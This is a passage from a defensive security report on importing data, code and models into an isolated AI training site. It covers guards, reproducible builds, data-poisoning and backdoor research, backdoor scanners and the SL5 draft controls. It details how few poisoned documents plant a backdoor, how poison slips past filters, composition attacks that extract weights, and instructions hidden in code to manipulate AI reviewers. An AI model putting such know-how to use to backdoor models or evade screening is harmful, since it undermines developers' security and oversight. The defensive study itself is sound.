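
OPSWAT's *Cross Domain Solutions* describes the company's version, meant for container archives, firmware and other files that ordinary scanners handle badly. The system makes two identical wrapped copies of each file. It sends one to an isolated inspection area, where tools unwrap and analyze it, and keeps the other untouched in a landing zone. Only a verdict of clean or malicious leaves the inspection area, and a clean verdict releases the landing-zone copy into the protected network. If the inspection area is on the low side of the last diode, the verdict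 travels inward and needs no outgoing path.

This arrangement keeps a file that exploits the inspection tools away from the high side, but such a file could still make those tools return a clean verdict. The site should inspect each file on a fresh machine, ideally on two machines with different tools, and release it only if both return a clean verdict. Each verdict must include the file's hash, or an attacker could get a harmless file approved and a different one released.

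Wrapping a file adds no evidence about its contents. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, points out that somebody still has to verify the file and remove active code after unwrapping it. For software imports, removing active code would leave nothing to import. NIST's rule on encrypted data also applies to wrapped files, so the site should permit them only on a route that ends in the inspection area.

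### Inspecting a compiled kernel

NVIDIA's compiled kernels normally use ELF, the standard format for programs on Linux. A guard can check that the header is valid, that every section lies within the file, and that the target chip is one the site owns. It can also compare the kernel's name, register count and fast memory requirement with what the site expects, and check a signature or hash over the whole file.

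The instructions themselves are harder to verify. NVIDIA publishes their names and supplies a tool that turns them into readable text, but it doesn't publish a complete specification of how they are encoded. A guard therefore can't strictly verify the format of the most important part of the file. AMD publishes instruction set manuals for its accelerators, so a guard could check kernels compiled for them more thoroughly.

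Some NVIDIA files also contain PTX, a documented intermediate language that the driver translates into machine code when a program starts. PTX is easier to read than machine code, but the accelerator runs code that did not exist when the guard checked the file. A site that approves exact machine code should translate PTX in advance and refuse files that still contain it.

### Why no general check can decide what a program will do

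No checker can always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. If one could, it could also tell whether any harmless program finishes, because adding a harmful step to the end of that program creates a new one that does harm only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another program finishes. Real computers have finite memory, so a perfect checker for them is possible in principle, but they have far too many states to search.

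Testing can also miss malicious code. A kernel could multiply matrices correctly except when one particular 64-bit pattern appears in its input. A trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including that pattern. According to NIST's catalogue, some malicious code will escape detection, and organizations should then rely on trusted procurement, secure coding and monitoring.

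Turing's result still allows a checker that verifies some programs and refuses all the others. Linux uses this approach for small programs that users load into the core of the operating system, rejecting any it cannot show to be safe. Many accelerator kernels suit such a checker. A typical matrix kernel runs its loops a predictable number of times and calculates memory addresses in a regular way, so a tool can often prove that it reads and writes only the arrays it was given. A container image with an operating system, a Python interpreter and hundreds of libraries is far too complex for this method. The premise about function therefore holds for whole images but only partly for kernels.

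A site can also check a kernel's results at run time. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, it can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes one test at most half the time and passes 20 tests less than once in a million. For matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, 20 tests need about 0.7% as many multiplications as the product itself. Accelerators round their results, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and an attacker could hide small errors within it. The test also can't detect a kernel that gives the right answer but changes something elsewhere in memory.

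### Rebuilding from source

Another approach is to import source code and build the programs inside the isolated environment. In a blog post on the Trivy attack, Robert concludes that independent rebuilding sharply reduces the effect of a compromised publisher. The attack did not affect Docker's own version of Trivy, which Docker builds from source. But Docker also locked those builds when it learned of the attack, to stop them from updating automatically to the compromised release. The protection therefore came from both the separate build and the delayed update.

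For a training site, the process could work as follows.

1. Staff on the low side select a version of the source code and record its hash, together with the exact version and hash of every dependency. Developers call this pinning.

2. Reviewers examine the code. After the first import they can concentrate on what has changed since the last approved version.

3. The source crosses the boundary as plain text, which the verifier for training text can check. The guard refuses compiled programs and other binary files in the source tree.

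4. A build machine without network access compiles the code. Anything missing from the approved list makes the build fail, so the build cannot silently download a substitute.

5. A second machine, under different administrators, repeats the build. If the hashes match, the site signs the result with its own key.

The text-only rule would have helped against the xz backdoor. Its author hid the malicious code in compressed test files, and the script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. A site that took only text from the repository would have received neither part. It would still have received any backdoor written as ordinary source code, so the review matters too. AI models make it practical to review millions of lines, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Security Level 5, warns that code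 may contain inputs designed to compromise AI-based review. A comment in the code, for example, could contain instructions addressed to the model.

Two builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons, such as the compiler recording the time, the name of the build directory or the order in which the disk listed the files. Reproducible builds hold these constant so that the same source always gives the same bytes. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has achieved this for most of its packages. Outside organizations can then rebuild the software too, because the site needs only their 32-byte hashes to compare the results. If an attacker had a 5% chance of compromising each of three independent builders, the chance of compromising all three would be 1 in 8,000.

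Builders that use the same compiler are not fully independent. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, without any trace in the source code. Every builder using that compiler would produce the same infected program, so the hashes would match. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this that builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build that source again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect matches its source, unless both compilers carry the same backdoor. The site still has to import at least one compiler as a binary, but it can choose which one and test it thoroughly.

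### PyTorch and libraries without source code

PyTorch's source is public, and a powerful machine can build it within a few hours. Nobody appears to have published a bit-for-bit match for its official accelerator packages, but the site can compare its own builds with each other instead of with the official files. The larger obstacle is the software underneath PyTorch, especially on NVIDIA hardware.

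| Component | Source code | What the site can do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Public | Build inside and compare hashes |
| NCCL, which moves data between accelerators | Public | Build inside |
| Kernels written in Triton or with CUTLASS | Public, or the site's own | Build inside, using NVIDIA's assembler |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's mathematical libraries | Closed | Import approved files by hash, or replace some functions |
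| NVIDIA's compiler and assembler | Mostly closed | Import approved files by hash |
| NVIDIA's driver | Part public, part closed | Build the public part; import the rest by hash |
| Accelerator firmware | Closed | Accept only versions that the manufacturer has signed |

Triton is an open-source language for writing kernels, and CUTLASS is NVIDIA's open collection of kernel code. A site could use them to replace much of what cuBLAS and cuDNN do, though this would take a lot of engineering and lose some speed. Every NVIDIA kernel still passes through a closed assembler, the program that produces the final machine code. Wheeler's test doesn't apply to the assembler because its source is unavailable, so the site has to trust NVIDIA to translate its kernels correctly.

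If a site cannot rebuild a library, it can check whether it received the same files as other customers. It can download the library at different times through unrelated accounts and compare the hashes with each other and with those from other customers. This would reveal a copy altered for one target, but not a compromise that reached every customer. The site can then run the library and open kernels on the same inputs and investigate any large differences in their outputs.

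AMD has published the source for most of its equivalent software, including the compiler and the mathematical libraries. A site with AMD accelerators could rebuild nearly everything except the firmware. This is a security advantage, though few developers would choose hardware for this reason alone.

### Software transfers in the US military

The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) already moves software through a cross-domain solution. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the agency's Citadel service was approved to use an Amazon Web Services system. The system connects two development environments, which DISA calls software factories, one on an unclassified network and one on a classified network. Before this, staff often had to carry files across on CDs.

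The approval is evidence against a strict reading of the premise about function, because officials accepted the risk of passing software through a guard even though nobody can fully check its behavior. It is weak evidence that the transfers are safe, because Mohseni doesn't describe which checks the system applies, how much it carries or how it treats programs without source code. DISA also controls the software factories on both sides, whereas much of what an AI site imports comes from strangers.

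### The Security Level 5 draft's rules for code

The Security Level 5 draft applies its strictest code rules in weight enclaves, which are separate networks inside the isolated site that hold the most valuable models. Its version of CM-7(5), NIST's control on authorized software, requires the enclaves to refuse every program that the site has not tested and signed. Engineers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

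Outside the enclaves, AI models may write and run research experiments that have not had full human review, provided the experiments run in confined machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues want to preserve rapid experimentation, which would end if each of thousands of automated experiments required a signature. A site could apply the same division to imports. A new Python package for a confined experiment might need only a trusted source, a scan and a waiting period, while anything bound for an enclave would need reviewed source and matching builds.

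Control SI-7(15), on code authentication, requires the accelerators in the enclaves to verify a signature on all code before running it, including each kernel (compiled operation) in a training job. This conflicts with the common practice of letting PyTorch and Triton compile new kernels while a program runs. A site would have to compile and sign every kernel in advance, for every input size it plans to use.

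Signing each operation separately is also not enough. One approved kernel might copy a block of memory, another might compress numbers, and a third might write results where the host computer can read them. An attacker who controls the host could run them in that order to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defenses. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the site could combine operations into larger kernels and verify that these cannot leak data. The draft says it is an open question whether either defense is feasible for real training workloads, and notes that current accelerators lack such protection.

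The looser zone also creates a second import path, because a researcher might later want to use code produced by a confined experiment in an enclave. A malicious package in the experiment could have altered that code. The site should therefore treat such code as a new import at the enclave's boundary, with its own review, build and signature, even though it was written inside the site.

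## Training data and models that are well formed but harmful

A site that verifies every format and builds its own software can still end up with a harmful model, because what the imported text teaches may be harmful. According to the premise about recognition, a guard can't help here because no rule separates harmful content from the rest. The evidence mostly supports this, but a training site can discard millions of suspicious documents without reading them, just as it discards malformed ones.

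### How guards check meaning

Guards apply word lists and range checks to short messages. NIST's catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint in part, also provides for human review of cases that software can't decide.

These checks work when the problem is visible in the item itself. A reviewer who knows which names are secret can read a document and see whether it contains one. But the effect of poisoned data often depends on how many similar documents the model is trained on. In the largest experiment described below, 100 planted documents had no effect, while 250 of the same kind installed a backdoor. A filter that examines one document at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

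Poisoned material can also look normal. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that opponents of AI use to spoil training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the public filters used to select training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

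Another kind of tool, a tarpit, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of one tarpit's output survived filtering, but adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. Developers designed these filters to remove junk, so an attacker can pass them easily. Common Crawl already holds 564 distinct documents from three sites that run such tools, and one tarpit page reached FineWeb, a published training set.

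### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. Each model had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and was trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A successful attack would produce a model that writes gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise writes normally.

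The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger appeared. A rise of 50 means that the text has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

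The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. In a 60-terabyte corpus, that is one part in 36 million. That corpus would have nearly 60 times as many tokens as the largest one in the experiment, so the claim that 250 documents would still be enough is an extrapolation. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might also need more examples than one that makes it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

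An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this with comments that a bot posts on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed filters for language, quality and other properties. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents.

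That figure assumes the attacker picks pages blindly. An attacker who tries only pages that have comment sections and that the crawler will visit needs about 6,300 attempts. Some sites require an account or remove spam, which would raise the number, but a botnet could probably overcome either obstacle.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation. Each poisoned comment is on a different page, so the documents as a whole are not copies of each other. Since a trigger has to repeat, a site could look for rare phrases that appear on many unrelated pages, but a great many product names, slogans and song lyrics also fit that description.

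### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Some data can carry an unwanted trait without any visible sign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a "student" model on those lists. Although the lists never mention cats, the student's outputs sometimes showed the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models.

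In the original work, the trait passed only between models built on the same base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. On either account, a site that trains a new model from scratch would face less risk.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) makes this less reassuring. It adapts the technique and reports that the attack works whichever model produced the data and whichever model learns from it. The attack survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. It could also install behavior that appears only after a password is given. The paper recommends also auditing the trained model and running tests that examine its internals.

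Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned text. This removed the signal from the cruder attacks, gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. A good paraphrase should preserve these claims because they are part of the text's meaning.

These results matter for corpora with a large share of synthetic text, such as Arcee's, because whoever controls the generating model might be able to pass on traits that no reader would notice. The experiment with numbers used only the teacher's output, so a trait may be much harder to pass on when the model also learns from trillions of tokens from other sources. A site with enough computing power can avoid this risk by importing the source text and generating the synthetic text inside with its own model.

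### Screening 10 billion documents

Current detectors perform poorly on attacks they were not built for. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested ready-made scanners on prompts that contained backdoor triggers. Two classifiers designed to catch malicious instructions flagged almost none of them. A gibberish detector caught 70% of the prompts in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters, but only 4% to 6% of those with an inserted trigger word. The figures are only a rough guide to screening training documents, because the scanners were tested on prompts to a model.

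A filter built to catch poisoned training data can also remove clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes such a filter for pairs of images and captions. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% of a mixed collection. The 20% figure is more relevant to web corpora, which are highly mixed.

Suppose a site has a far better detector, which catches 99% of poisoned documents and flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the detector raises about 10 million flags and misses two or three poisoned documents. Only about one flag in 40,000 is correct. If a person spends 30 seconds on each flag, the review takes about 83,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 42 people at 2,000 hours each. Each reviewer would read 240,000 documents that year and see about six poisoned ones, and people who search for such rare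 targets tend to miss them.

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Flags | Review at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 42 person-years |
| 5% | 500 million | 2,100 person-years |
| 20% | 2 billion | 8,300 person-years |

The calculation is a strong argument against human review of a whole corpus, but a weaker one against screening. The site can simply discard everything the detector flags, as it does with malformed pages, and even a 5% loss would be tolerable. It should check what kinds of text it loses, because a detector might flag most poetry or most text in a small language.

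AI models can also do some of the review. At a guess, a model could check a document for a tenth of a cent, so checking 10 million flagged documents would cost $10,000 and checking the whole corpus would cost $10 million. A large developer could afford either. But instructions hidden in the documents could manipulate the model, and it would be no more likely than a person to find a love of cats in a list of numbers.

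The 99% detection rate is the least realistic part of the calculation. A detector wouldn't need to be that good, since catching 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. But a detector's misses are not independent of each other, because an attacker who finds one style of document that gets through can write all 250 in that style. Graf and colleagues reasonably assume that attackers can run the public filtering tools themselves. A site should therefore keep at least some of its detectors private and use several that work in different ways.

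If a detector really caught 99% of planted documents, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 to get 250 through. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, planting that many would take about 19 million attempts. So a good detector makes a crude attack much harder, even if a skilled attacker can get around it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

When a site imports a checkpoint, someone else has controlled all of its training, which allows stronger attacks than planting documents in the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. In the paper's example, a company hired to train a bank's loan-decision model could later sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount,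 that guarantees approval.

One of the paper's methods works on any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the classifier's decision if they do. Only someone with the private key can produce such an input. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. But a tester who can read the weights might notice the extra component.

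Another method defeats testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that compute random features from the input and then learn how much weight to give each one. A dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

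The proof for this second method covers two kinds of simple model, including neural networks with one hidden layer, but not large language models. It also assumes that the attacker controls the randomness in training. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a site that trains its own model on an imported corpus, because the site chooses its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors installed through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

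*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more precise reason for optimism about poisoned data. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers and teaches it to a model through labeled examples. A defender who obtains the same number of labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

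Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the prompt, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographic key. The result covers only attacks in which the secret rule affects nothing but the labels. The defender also needs examples of triggers to begin with. A site that had already found part of an attack could use those examples to find the rest, but a guard that doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has none.

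### Scanning a trained model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that installed the backdoor. When the scanner prompts such a model with the special markers of its chat format, the model often reproduces parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments of this text. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Even part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

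According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 20%. All the models had 14 billion weights or fewer. Microsoft warns that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

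*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a different planted backdoor, related to Harry Potter, that was much harder to elicit. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, but a score that compares the suspect model with a second one made that text stand out. The paper also applied the comparison to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a published model from Alibaba, and politically sensitive topics about China stood out most. The comparison can therefore find conditional behavior that a real developer trained into a model.

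Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights for *ToxScreen*. They assumed the tester knows what kind of bad behavior to look for but has no training data or clean model for comparison. One test inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the insertions by how often the bad behavior appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

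This overstates what a real tester could do, because the list already included the trigger. If the trigger is one token, a tester could try every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 with about 19 million runs of the model. A five-token phrase has about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> possibilities. Three methods that search for triggers by following the model's gradients never found the actual trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

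Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example by making a model write insecure code all the time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is useless in that case. However, behavior that appears all the time is easier to find with ordinary tests.

### Narrow triggers and later training

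Isolation gives a site some protection against narrow triggers, because an outsider can't type a secret phrase into the model. They would have to send the phrase in with another import, or choose a trigger that will appear without their help. Some of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* respond to a statement that the year is 2027, and others to any discussion of Elon Musk. A similar trigger, such as a date or a research topic, could activate a backdoor inside the site. The protection ends when the developer releases the model to the public.

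Later training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. Graf and colleagues used poisoned training data to make small models favor one company over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

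Other results are less encouraging. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, though the researchers had installed the backdoors after pretraining. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes part of the model. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%. But a backdoor that made the model's tone negative became stronger when they pruned 90%, even though the model had lost nearly all its general knowledge. A site can't assume that further training has removed a model's backdoors, and has to test the model again afterward.

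### The Security Level 5 draft

The Security Level 5 (SL5) draft uses cross-domain controls against training data and models that are well formed but harmful. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group that wrote the draft as a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and security specialists. The name comes from a five-level security scale by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. A system at Level 5 should withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

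The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue, so it reprints selected controls and adds requirements for AI sites. NIST's rules for guards, such as linear pipelines and independent filters, are enhancements of AC-4, the control on information flow. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. Their web edition, which they updated on June 4, has the same version number and contains 43 controls.

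| Control | Subject | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4 | Information flow | All outside data waits in a physically separate staging area; only data that passes screening moves on |
| AC-4(15) | Unsanctioned information | Poisoning, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) count as unsanctioned |
| AC-4(9) | Human review | People review quarantined data, either all of it or a sample, before the site clears or rejects it |
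| SI-3 | Malicious code | Adversarial content counts as malicious code, with automatic detector updates, alerts and handling of false alarms |

The screening covers text, images, video, audio, code and structured data, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Under a related control, the site keeps samples of the attacks it finds and records which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve.

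Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defenses are not sufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They call robust detection an open research problem, require sites to invest in it, and list its feasibility among their main open questions. Meanwhile, data that passes the automated screen may move on, although passing is weak evidence that the data contains no carefully written poisoned documents.

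The draft's overview suggests that people review all outside data, but the control requires this only for quarantined items, which is the only practical reading for a corpus. The control also allows the site to review a sample large enough to validate the detector. Reviewing a sample of flagged documents can show how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how much poison it catches. In the example above, 10,000 randomly chosen flags would take 83 hours to review and would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a poisoned document. The site should instead plant its own test documents in the staging area, count how many the detector finds, and remove them all afterward.

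A rule that treats jailbreak attempts as malicious code also needs exceptions. Developers train models to resist jailbreaks by showing them examples, so a site that refused every example would make its own models less safe.

Rescanning is the most useful of these requirements because it lets the site find harmful documents that it imported before researchers discovered the attack. The site can run the new detector on the copy of the corpus that it kept on the low side, then send in only the hashes of the documents to remove, a list small enough to cross the diode in under a second. Deleting a document doesn't undo its effect on models already trained on it, so the site also needs a record of which models trained on which documents, and it may have to retrain some of those models.

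### Provenance, source selection and testing

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and what has happened to it since, stop some attacks that screening would miss. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to replace 0.01% of the images in a dataset distributed only as a list of web addresses. Checking each download against a hash recorded when the curators made the list would expose the replacements, but not any poison that was already there.

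Choosing better sources reduces the number of people who can plant harmful data, but a developer who refused the open web would lose most of the available text. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Attackers can also poison carefully selected sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Using older archives is an easier way to reduce the risk, because text that an archive collected and hashed ten years ago can't contain poison that somebody planted last month.

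Strict selection is much more practical for fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether poisoning succeeds during fine-tuning, even when clean examples increase from 1,000 to 100,000. But one person could read 100,000 short examples in about five months at 30 seconds each, so a small team can review the whole set. The site's own staff can also write the most sensitive examples.

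Tests of the trained model don't depend on how the harm got in. They can find a trait that passed through innocent-looking numbers, if somebody thinks to test for it. A site could first train a small pilot model on the same corpus. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than the size of the model, the pilot should pick up the same backdoor. A pilot with 600 million weights needs less than a twentieth of the computing of a model with 13 billion, so the site could scan it much more thoroughly with the same amount of computing.

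A site that imports a checkpoint can't choose the data or repeat the training, so it has to rely on the developer's reputation and on tests that may miss a narrow trigger. Monitoring the model while it works may also catch a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple probes of a model's internal activity detected when a backdoor was about to activate, without knowing the trigger. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. For its most sensitive work, a developer that can afford to train its own base model from selected sources should do that rather than import one.

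## Authorizing each data flow when data and software change constantly

After a site decides how to check text, weights and code, someone still has to approve each route by which they enter. This per-flow authorization formally approves one data flow, defined by its source, destination, data type and rules. The premise that AI imports change too often for such approvals to stay current applies much more to software, where each release can behave differently, than to training data. In the US military, an authorization covers a type of data and the rules for checking it, so millions of different messages can pass under one approval.

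### What US officials approve

The main rules for US military networks are in the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), or DoD Instruction 8540.01. The instruction is still in force. The department, which now uses the name Department of War, still included it in its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, in September 2026, with one administrative change from 2017. Some of the offices it names have changed. As Adam explains, an NSA office now manages cross-domain products in place of the one named in the instruction.

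Suppose a unit wants to bring weather reports from an unclassified network into a secret one. It first goes to its service's cross-domain support office and describes the data, the two networks and the effect on its mission. The office may conclude that the unit doesn't need a cross-domain connection. Under the Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024), the request must be signed by a colonel or a civilian of equivalent grade, who must have authority to commit the money.

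The unit then needs a product from the baseline list, which contains laboratory-tested cross-domain solutions with long-term support. The Department of Defense wants units to use a shared service if one meets the need. If none does, the unit can use another organization's guard, install a listed product or modify one. It may develop a new product only if none of these options works. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) separately covers shared services for the whole Army.

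In the laboratory, assessors check that the guard meets its specification, and NSA runs or oversees attempts to break into new products and new versions. After the developers have dealt with all high-risk findings, assessors test the guard where it will operate, connected to the real networks. The unit needs an interim authorization even for this second test.

An authorization covers only named classification levels, data types, filters and flows, so a unit approved to send weather reports can't start sending photographs through the same guard.

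The official responsible for the system must accept the risk to that system, and a department-wide committee, or a working group acting for it, must accept the risk to everyone else on the connected networks. The Army also has separate officials approve operating the guard and connecting it. All of them are generals or senior civilian executives.

### How long approval takes and how long it lasts

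Few figures are public for how long authorization takes. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, a vendor's guide to the process, the laboratory assessment takes six to nine months. The whole process can take months or years, and the longest stage is usually the design work and paperwork before testing. Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

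A unit that can use an existing product usually skips most of this and goes almost directly to authorization. Neither source gives a duration for that shorter route, which an AI site would want to use most often.

For a critical need, the chair of the working group can also grant an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours, and the full review follows. Officials can therefore decide quickly when they are willing to accept less evidence, and most of the usual delay comes from producing that evidence.

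An authorization lasts up to three years, and the responsible official reviews it every year. To renew it, that official confirms in writing that the unit still needs the flow and that the guard's security settings have not changed. Nobody may change an operating guard without prior approval. If someone finds a guard running outside its approved configuration, the chain of command must be told immediately and must decide whether to disconnect it.

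An AI lab might change a dataset, library or kernel every day. If each change needed its own laboratory assessment of six to nine months, about 180 to 270 assessments would be in progress at any time, too many for any developer to manage.

### Changes that don't need a new laboratory test

US rules are much less demanding than that calculation assumes. The Department of Defense requires a laboratory assessment for a new technology, a new filter or a significant change to security settings. If the laboratory has already assessed the product, only the affected parts need testing again. Adam notes that an existing product will often work with new rule sets or schemas. Adam also lists separate tests for rule sets, for components of a filter pipeline and for changes since the last assessment.

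At an AI site, another month of web text in an approved format therefore needs no new approval. A higher limit on document length changes the rules, so somebody has to test and approve it before use. A parser for a new file format is a new filter and goes back to the laboratory. Most changes to a corpus are of the first kind, but the premise about stability does not distinguish between the three.

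Officials can also approve identical copies of a guard together, up to a set maximum number. The copies must have the same hardware, software, settings, data types and data flows, and face similar risks. In the Army's example, a guard built into the Abrams tank needs only one record for the whole fleet, with a note of how many are operating. A training site with 13 parallel import lanes could do the same, provided it checks that every lane has the same rules.

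Approval of a shared service also covers new users who need no changes to it, so a second research team could use an approved text path immediately.

### Approving an item, a data type, a source or a pipeline

A private lab is free to decide what its approvals cover. An official can approve one exact item by its hash, any item of a certain data type that passes the rules, or anything from a named source. The official can also approve a pipeline, which is a fixed series of checks and the evidence each must produce. Any item that completes the series may then enter without the official seeing it.

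A lab that already imports web text might want to add recordings of robot movements, which a university publishes every week in a format new to the lab. A month later, an engineer might want to replace version 2.3 of an open-source kernel with 2.4. How much new approval these changes need depends heavily on the authorization scheme.

| What the official approves | New format for robot recordings | Kernel version 2.4 |
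|---|---|---|
| Item | Each weekly delivery, by the hash of its manifest (52 decisions a year) | The new version, by its hash |
| Data type | The format and its rules, once | Nothing, if it is the same kind of file for the same chip |
| Source | The university, once | Nothing, if its developer already has approval |
| Pipeline | The new converter and any new verifier rules | Nothing, unless it needs a new compiler or a different test |

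Approval by data type works well for the recordings. Once a verifier can check the format completely, later files pose no new danger to the software that reads them. The lab should also approve the source, because a format check can't detect false data. Approving only the source would be a mistake, because the university could change its format and the new files would enter without anyone having examined how to check them.

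Approval by data type is dangerous for the kernel. Version 2.4 has the same format as version 2.3, so it needs no new approval even though its code has changed. Approval by source has the same weakness, as the malicious Trivy release showed.

A lab should probably approve each kernel version individually if it uses only a handful of kernels. For hundreds of packages, it is more practical for the official to approve a procedure once, such as a review of the changed source code, a waiting period, two matching builds and a set of tests. The site then adds the hash of each version that completes the procedure to its approved list, so it still has a record of exactly what it admitted. Mohseni reports official approval for moving software between DISA's development environments, so US officials have authorized a route for code that will keep changing.

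The lab can avoid much of the work on the robot recordings too, by converting them on the low side into the plain arrays that its verifier already accepts for sound or images. The converter is new, but it runs on an expendable machine, and the verifier at the boundary doesn't change. Transform and verify therefore also makes approvals last longer, because most changes affect only the side of the boundary where a compromise does the least damage.

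### New formats without new filters

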